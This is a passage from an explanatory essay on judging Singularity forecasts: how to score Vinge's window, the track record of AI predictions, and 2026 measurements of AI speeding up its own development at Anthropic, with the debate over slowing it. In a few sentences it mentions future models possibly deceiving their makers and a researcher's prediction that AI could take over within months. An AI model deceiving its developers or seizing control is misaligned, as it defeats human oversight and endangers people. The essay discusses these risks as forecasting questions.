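| Rising, 5% on each side | 30.1% | 83% | 2.4 | 13.7 |
| Even, 10% on each side | 22.3% | 55% | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Even, 1% on each side | 16.1% | 94% | 4.4 | 68 |

How the forecast spreads its probability across the window matters most at the end of 2026. If there has been no singularity by then, that counts more against the forecast if the most likely years have passed than if they are still to come. By the end of 2030 the whole window has passed, so the spread no longer matters, and the strength of the evidence depends on what Vinge meant by "surprised". If he gave a singularity after 2030 a 1 per cent chance rather than 10 per cent, the evidence against him is ten times as strong.

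An even spread also means that the chance of a Singularity in a given year, if none has come yet, rises from 3.6 per cent in 2005 to 18 per cent in 2027 and 41 per cent in 2030. Vinge did not predict such a rise. It occurs because each year is assigned the same 3.5 percentage points, while the total probability left for that year and later shrinks.

### The record of AI forecasters

A large collection of forecasts might show whether forecasters in general have any skill, even if single forecasts are hard to judge. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI, made since 1950 and gathered by two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, the closest event to a Singularity that has a long record of predictions.

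The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. This looked bad for the experts, whose predictions seemed no different from those of amateurs or from those already proved wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and amateur predictions rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of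 person who made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now appear to differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who try to build AGI expect it soonest. They may know more than others, or people who already think AGI will succeed may be more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, favours the second explanation and thinks such selection could shift experts' dates by decades.

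The preference for dates about 20 years away remains after the correction in every group except "others". Critics usually say that forecasters find such dates convenient, because they are close enough to make the work seem important but too far off to embarrass anyone soon. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the data, predictions made before and after 2000 also put AI a similar number of years away, so the expected date seems to move later as time passes.

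A predicted date that keeps moving further into the future is suspicious but doesn't prove bias. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is always 3.4 per cent a year. An ideal forecaster would say in 1980 that AI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years, and would say the same in 2000 and 2020 if it still hadn't arrived. A retreating date is a fault only if the forecaster claimed to be measuring steady progress toward a goal. This criticism applies to someone who counts doublings of computer power, but less to someone waiting for an idea.

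Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguished "grind", steady work that managers can schedule, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as weak evidence that a proof wasn't imminent. By a common rule of thumb, a problem that has been open for T years has a t/(T + t) chance of being solved in the next t years. In 2012 the hypothesis was 153 years old, so the chance of a proof within 14 years was 14/167, or about 8 per cent. The proof came in the fourteenth year. The rule could still be right, since events with an 8 per cent chance happen about one time in twelve, but the proof shows how little warning there may be before an insight.

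The collection of predictions is also biased toward early dates. People who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it than people who don't, and researchers' search methods can miss predictions that AI won't arrive by a given date. In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. AI Impacts (2015) points out that the original dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. Leaving out predictions like Kapor's makes the average date too early.

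### Do people predict their own rescue?

A more personal explanation is that forecasters hope the technology will arrive in time to save them from death. In 1993, Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds onto computers. The predicted dates tended to fall around each colleague's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later generalized this into the Maes-Garreau law, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, people date hopeful predictions to the latest point they could still live to see.

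Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of them, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the gaps between predicted AI and expected death were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17 per cent would fall in that ten-year band by chance. The result is therefore close to chance, and much weaker than Maes's list suggested.

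The test covers only the strict form of the claim. A 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years might be just as hopeful about living to see it, but would count as evidence against the law. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so he could count for or against the law depending on which of his dates one uses and how long one expects him to live. A hopeful motive would be a reason to examine the argument for a date more closely, but it wouldn't make the date wrong.

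### Kurzweil's grades and long-range forecasting

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions to have a track record. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong later asked volunteers on LessWrong to grade the book's predictions for 2009, and they judged roughly as many wrong as right. When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

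Kurzweil and the volunteers marked the predictions differently largely because the wording is vague. A prediction that people will commonly use some device can be right or wrong depending on what "commonly" means. The volunteers were not a random sample of qualified judges, and the outcomes of many predictions are correlated. Still, the results fit the expectation that longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Most of the predictions concern products and habits, so even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence about his 2045 forecast.

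*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies. It concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than unaided judgement. But five famous cases can't show how common these faults are.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best data on long forecasts, though they are about politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored experts' predictions from 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with 25-year forecasts on some subjects, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

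The method worked because there were many countries to ask about and the questions had clear answers. Tetlock and his colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A singularity, by contrast, would be a single event that breaks with the past.

Relying on forecasters who have done well on other questions doesn't solve this problem. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* discusses a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, estimated threats to humanity. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. The superforecasters had earned their records mostly on political and economic questions with near deadlines. Those records are a reason to take the superforecasters seriously, but there is little evidence that their skill carries over to AI or to distant dates.

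Armstrong and Sotala explain why practice hasn't helped. Studies of expertise find that people become good judges when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day. Vinge's forecast window runs until 2030, and he died in 2024 without learning whether he was right.

### Why forecasts about routes are harder still

There will be at most one singularity, so nobody can test the forecasts for the routes it doesn't take. Suppose two people both give machine intelligence a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, while one gives brain emulation a 10 per cent chance and the other gives it 60. They disagree about which route is safer, but they will get the same score if machine intelligence comes first.

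The surviving part of the forecast is also hard to score. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a disaster as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. If there is no disaster, a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.09 and a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001. If there is a disaster, they score 0.49 and about 0.98, but there may be no one alive to compare them. People who are alive to compare the scores will therefore find that the lower forecast did better, even if the higher one was a better estimate of the risk.

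Scorers would also need to agree on which route led to the Singularity. Alpöge guided Claude through the early part of the proof, and humans and machine each contributed something the other lacked. If historians dated the Singularity to November 2026, some would call it machine intelligence and others intelligence amplification, and Vinge's four routes allow either answer.

The outcome of a singularity could take much longer to settle than its date. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the early decades look like success, so someone who scored the outcome after five years could mistake a failure for a success.

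### What a scorable forecast would contain

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is a good model for a forecast that can be scored. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, and the rules set how many judges the computer must fool. Both sides accepted this test before they knew the result, though people can argue about whether it is a good test of intelligence.

A forecast of a singularity could be nearly as clear if it included the following:

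- An event that outsiders can check. For Good's explosion, this might be an AI system that designs and trains a successor which beats it on a set of tests fixed beforehand, with no human making any research decision.
- Probabilities for several dates, such as 10 per cent by the end of 2028, 25 per cent by 2032 and 50 per cent by 2045. These show the shape that Vinge's window leaves out, and they include the chance that it never happens.
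- A named person or panel to decide disputed cases, and a rule for what happens if the evidence stays secret inside a company.
- The policies it assumes, with a second set of probabilities in case governments restrict the work.
- For claims about routes, a probability that each route comes first, a rule for mixed cases, and an outcome measured at a stated time, such as whether elected governments still control their armies 20 years later.

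Vinge's own sense of "singularity" can be tested, though it is the hardest to test. If old models of the future stop working, ordinary forecasts should start to fail. Suppose a panel publishes ranges every year for 100 quantities, including prices, death rates and energy use, and is 90 per cent sure of each. In a normal year, about 10 should fall outside their ranges. If 40 did so for several years running, and the panel could trace most of the misses to AI, that would be good evidence of a singularity in his sense. A war or a pandemic could also produce 40 misses, so the test has to include the cause.

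Scoring one forecast about one event would reveal little about the forecaster's skill. Forecasters could also make nearer-term predictions that follow from their argument, such as how much AI research will run without human help in each of the next five years. Twenty such predictions would give them a track record by 2031, whether or not anything had happened that deserved to be called a Singularity.

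## What the measurements of 2026 say about the route and the date

By late 2026, AI companies were using their own models to help build the next ones, which is close to the machine route that Good described. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that one of these companies, Anthropic, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Several forecasters then moved their dates to 2027. Whether they were right depends on what METR measured and which event each forecaster was predicting.

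### The route under way

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Taken far enough, this would lead to what it calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Investors are funding the same route. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Another company, Discovery Loop, has backing from Google and plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. Brain emulation, implants and biological enhancement are far behind.

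People still run the research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR learned that research there advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. Vinge might have counted this as intelligence amplification, because teams of people are doing the work with very good tools.

That stage may be short. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company could remove the bottleneck by letting AI review the code, but that would turn amplification into machine intelligence and give people one fewer chance to notice a mistake.

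### How long a task AI can do

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means that the AI has an even chance of finishing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the AI itself takes.

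Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. Human experts do the tasks while METR times them, and each model then tries each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. This amounts to

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The chance of success then reaches 80 per cent when t/h is a quarter, so the 80 per cent horizon is only 3 hours. A company that needs reliable work will care more about the second figure.

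According to METR estimates reported in the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 6 months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each rate is based on only two models, so the change in speed is less certain than the overall rise.

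METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in the spring of 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and METR has few tasks long enough for such a model to fail. One or two results can therefore move the estimate by hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add because experts have to complete them first.

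Even a perfect measurement would be hard to convert into a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their group, the AI Futures Project, produced *AI 2027* and had used time horizons as the main basis for its forecasts.

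### Capability indexes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models with results from different tests. The scale is arbitrary, so the rate at which the best score rises is more informative than the score itself.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. This is a much better test than closeness of fit, which misled Makarenko. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning model was o1, so the acceleration began in 2024, well before AI did much AI research.

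The public index has risen steadily since. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year. Its estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam also saw no rise in the rate of progress.

Four months earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought it was too early to tell. Mythos might be a sign of acceleration, but it was a single model, and Anthropic might have achieved the result with an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't sustain. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

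### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data. They saw information about training and computing power, studied unreleased models' scores, and interviewed staff. They published their findings on 5 November.

Their main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. METR had doubts that this interval doesn't account for, and would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3.

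The unreleased models made a large difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal scores don't fit that account. Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including newer models. So Naam and METR could both have read their data correctly.

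METR also had an answer to Todd's suspicion about computing power. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone makes it

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, likewise estimate 1.7. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of all progress normally comes from adding computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up. The other half would then have to go 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7.

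The 80 per cent is the weakest number in this calculation, and METR calls it very uncertain. Outsiders can't check it and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which is a reasonable worry.

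Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models for free, and that METR's team disagreed about some of the findings. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want its progress to look fast.

The index may overstate the speed-up for two reasons. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may be where AI improves most. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. If the normal rate were 20 per cent higher than METR's baseline, for example, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times.

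### How much of the research AI does

If AI is causing most of the acceleration, it should also be doing much of the work. Anthropic has an index of the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own Claude models to make the ratings, so the result could be wrong if they overrate Claude's work.

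The figure is roughly compatible with METR's. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and did not affect the rest, the whole would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast by Amdahl's law. AI's help with the other 74 per cent could explain the difference between 1.35 and 1.7, and Anthropic's researchers say they mostly use AI for such help.

Two measurements five months apart can't show whether the index will reach 100 per cent. If the share keeps rising by 5 points a month, it reaches 90 per cent around September 2027, while a logistic curve through the same two points reaches 90 per cent around January 2027. The share could also level off at 50 per cent if the remaining work is harder to automate. By Amdahl's law, the last few per cent may matter most, because the work that isn't automated limits the overall speed-up.

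Employees' own estimates of AI's effect are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a programmer who writes 12 times as much code may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

A controlled experiment should be more reliable, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest trial with software developers had given an unreliable result, partly because more of them refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The developers who refuse are probably those who gain most from AI, so leaving them out makes it look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part.

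### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Writers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has already begun, but they often mean different things by the term. In a July note for METR (2026), two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compared the definitions. Some people use the term whenever better AI helps to make better AI. Others require growth faster than exponential, or AI development with no humans involved. By the first definition, the process is well under way at Anthropic, but AI development with no humans involved has not started there.

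The economists therefore asked whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The least certain step is how much faster researchers find better algorithms with a more capable model. The acceleration could stall if data, computing power or experiments run short, or if the gains are specific to algorithms or to research and development. The economists did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, though they called their estimates "very loose".

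In September, Chan and colleagues drew on the same paper and concluded that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. They also described current weaknesses, such as GPT-6's failure on some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check their answers, and this may also work for much AI research. In biology, the answers often come from slow and expensive experiments. An intelligence explosion could therefore make AI far better at software long before it made AI better at everything. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would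 hit a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could take different forms. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation that reaches a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. The simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Ord points out that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

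If the doublings of AI capability take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 24 months. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months, they also keep getting faster, but their total length has no limit. The first four doublings take 22.5 months in the first case and 25 in the second, so early data would hardly distinguish the two. METR's single estimate of one change of pace, at one company, can't show which kind of growth will follow.

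### What the forecasters are dating

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones in its forecasts. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

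The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions. At the end of 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the group's model then put superintelligence in 2034. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that time horizons were doubling faster than he had thought. He also changed his judgement of what the milestone requires, lowering the 80 per cent time horizon from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

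In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's report, he and his colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also estimated that the speedup in progress from AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

That supports only one of the story's predictions. In the story, AI makes research about 50 times faster by the autumn of 2027. Getting from 1.7 to 50 would take almost five more doublings in less than a year. The present speed is also no evidence about whether later models will deceive their makers, and both endings of the story depend on that.

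Lifland and colleagues used several methods in November. Extending the recent trend in research ability gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for automation gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's main model gave February 2027, but only after an adjustment. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4 per cent, so the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up. This makes sense if the estimate is right, but if it is too high, the adjustment discards most of the realistic futures and keeps the fastest. Adding a lower estimate of 1.2 for May made the predicted dates later.

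Other people who expect rapid progress disagree about how rapid it will be. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less than an even chance and worries that some forecasters are overreacting to METR's report. He also describes a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects AI to take over AI research from end to end, leading to a future that is nearly impossible to forecast, which is very close to Vinge's definition of the Singularity. The Decoder reported in May that Clark put the chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

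Forecasters outside this circle usually give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters on the website Metaculus answer two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system to pass several tests, including an old video game. The harder one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car.

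| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark, May | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
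| Chan and colleagues, September | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, from tentative extrapolations |
| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical jobs | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

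Some of the spread comes from the choice of event. The same Metaculus community gave dates more than four years apart for two different events. Conditions also affect the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80 per cent. The panel therefore gave roughly a 40 per cent chance of the event by 2050, and its median without the condition would be later.

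But definitions don't explain the largest gap in the table. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is harder to achieve than the institute's version of general AI, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it more than twenty years sooner. The panel answered before METR's report, so some of its members may have moved to earlier dates since, but six months of news can't explain so large a difference. It mostly reflects disagreement about whether rapid progress in software research will carry over to everything else that professionals do.

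### Slowing down as a way to choose the beginning

On 12 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

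Amodei was proposing a different way to begin a singularity by the same route. The first superhuman mind would still be a machine, but people would have more time to study each model before building the next. Suppose a dangerous milestone is two years away at the old pace of progress. At twice that pace it arrives in one year, so returning to the old pace gains a year. If AI later makes progress ten times as fast as the old pace, the same distance takes about ten weeks, and returning to the old pace gains nearly 22 months. A slowdown therefore gains the most time just as AI begins to speed up its own development, when the competitive advantage from continuing is also greatest.

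Lifland and colleagues go further and propose an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to give a Superhuman AI Researcher the right goals. They also warn that China could probably steal the method for training one. Christiano likewise wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Such a pause needn't last the decades that enhancing human intelligence first would require.

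Trump objected that he would never "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in September. Opponents of a slowdown can also appeal to Vinge's argument that holding back only lets a competitor get there first. That argument is strongest against one company slowing down alone and weaker against an agreement that binds its rivals, which is why Anthropic had called in June for a way to slow or pause development worldwide that everyone could verify. Delay also harms people who need the medicines that faster research might bring, as Chan and colleagues accept.

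Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse powers to slow AI by holding back every company except one it favours. Company leaders who agree to slow down together could also be protecting their lead over newer competitors, and Huang's company profits from selling more chips. These motives don't make the argument wrong, but they are reasons not to let the industry set the terms of an agreement.

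Chan and colleagues suggest considering a rule that limits how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Inspectors would need to measure that rise, but time horizons are unreliable at the level where the limit would matter, and public indexes leave out unreleased models. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which could solve part of the problem. METR's visit was separate from that commitment, but McCandlish thought it illustrated well why such evaluators are useful. Inspectors enforcing a limit would also need the authority to act on evidence that the company keeps from the public.
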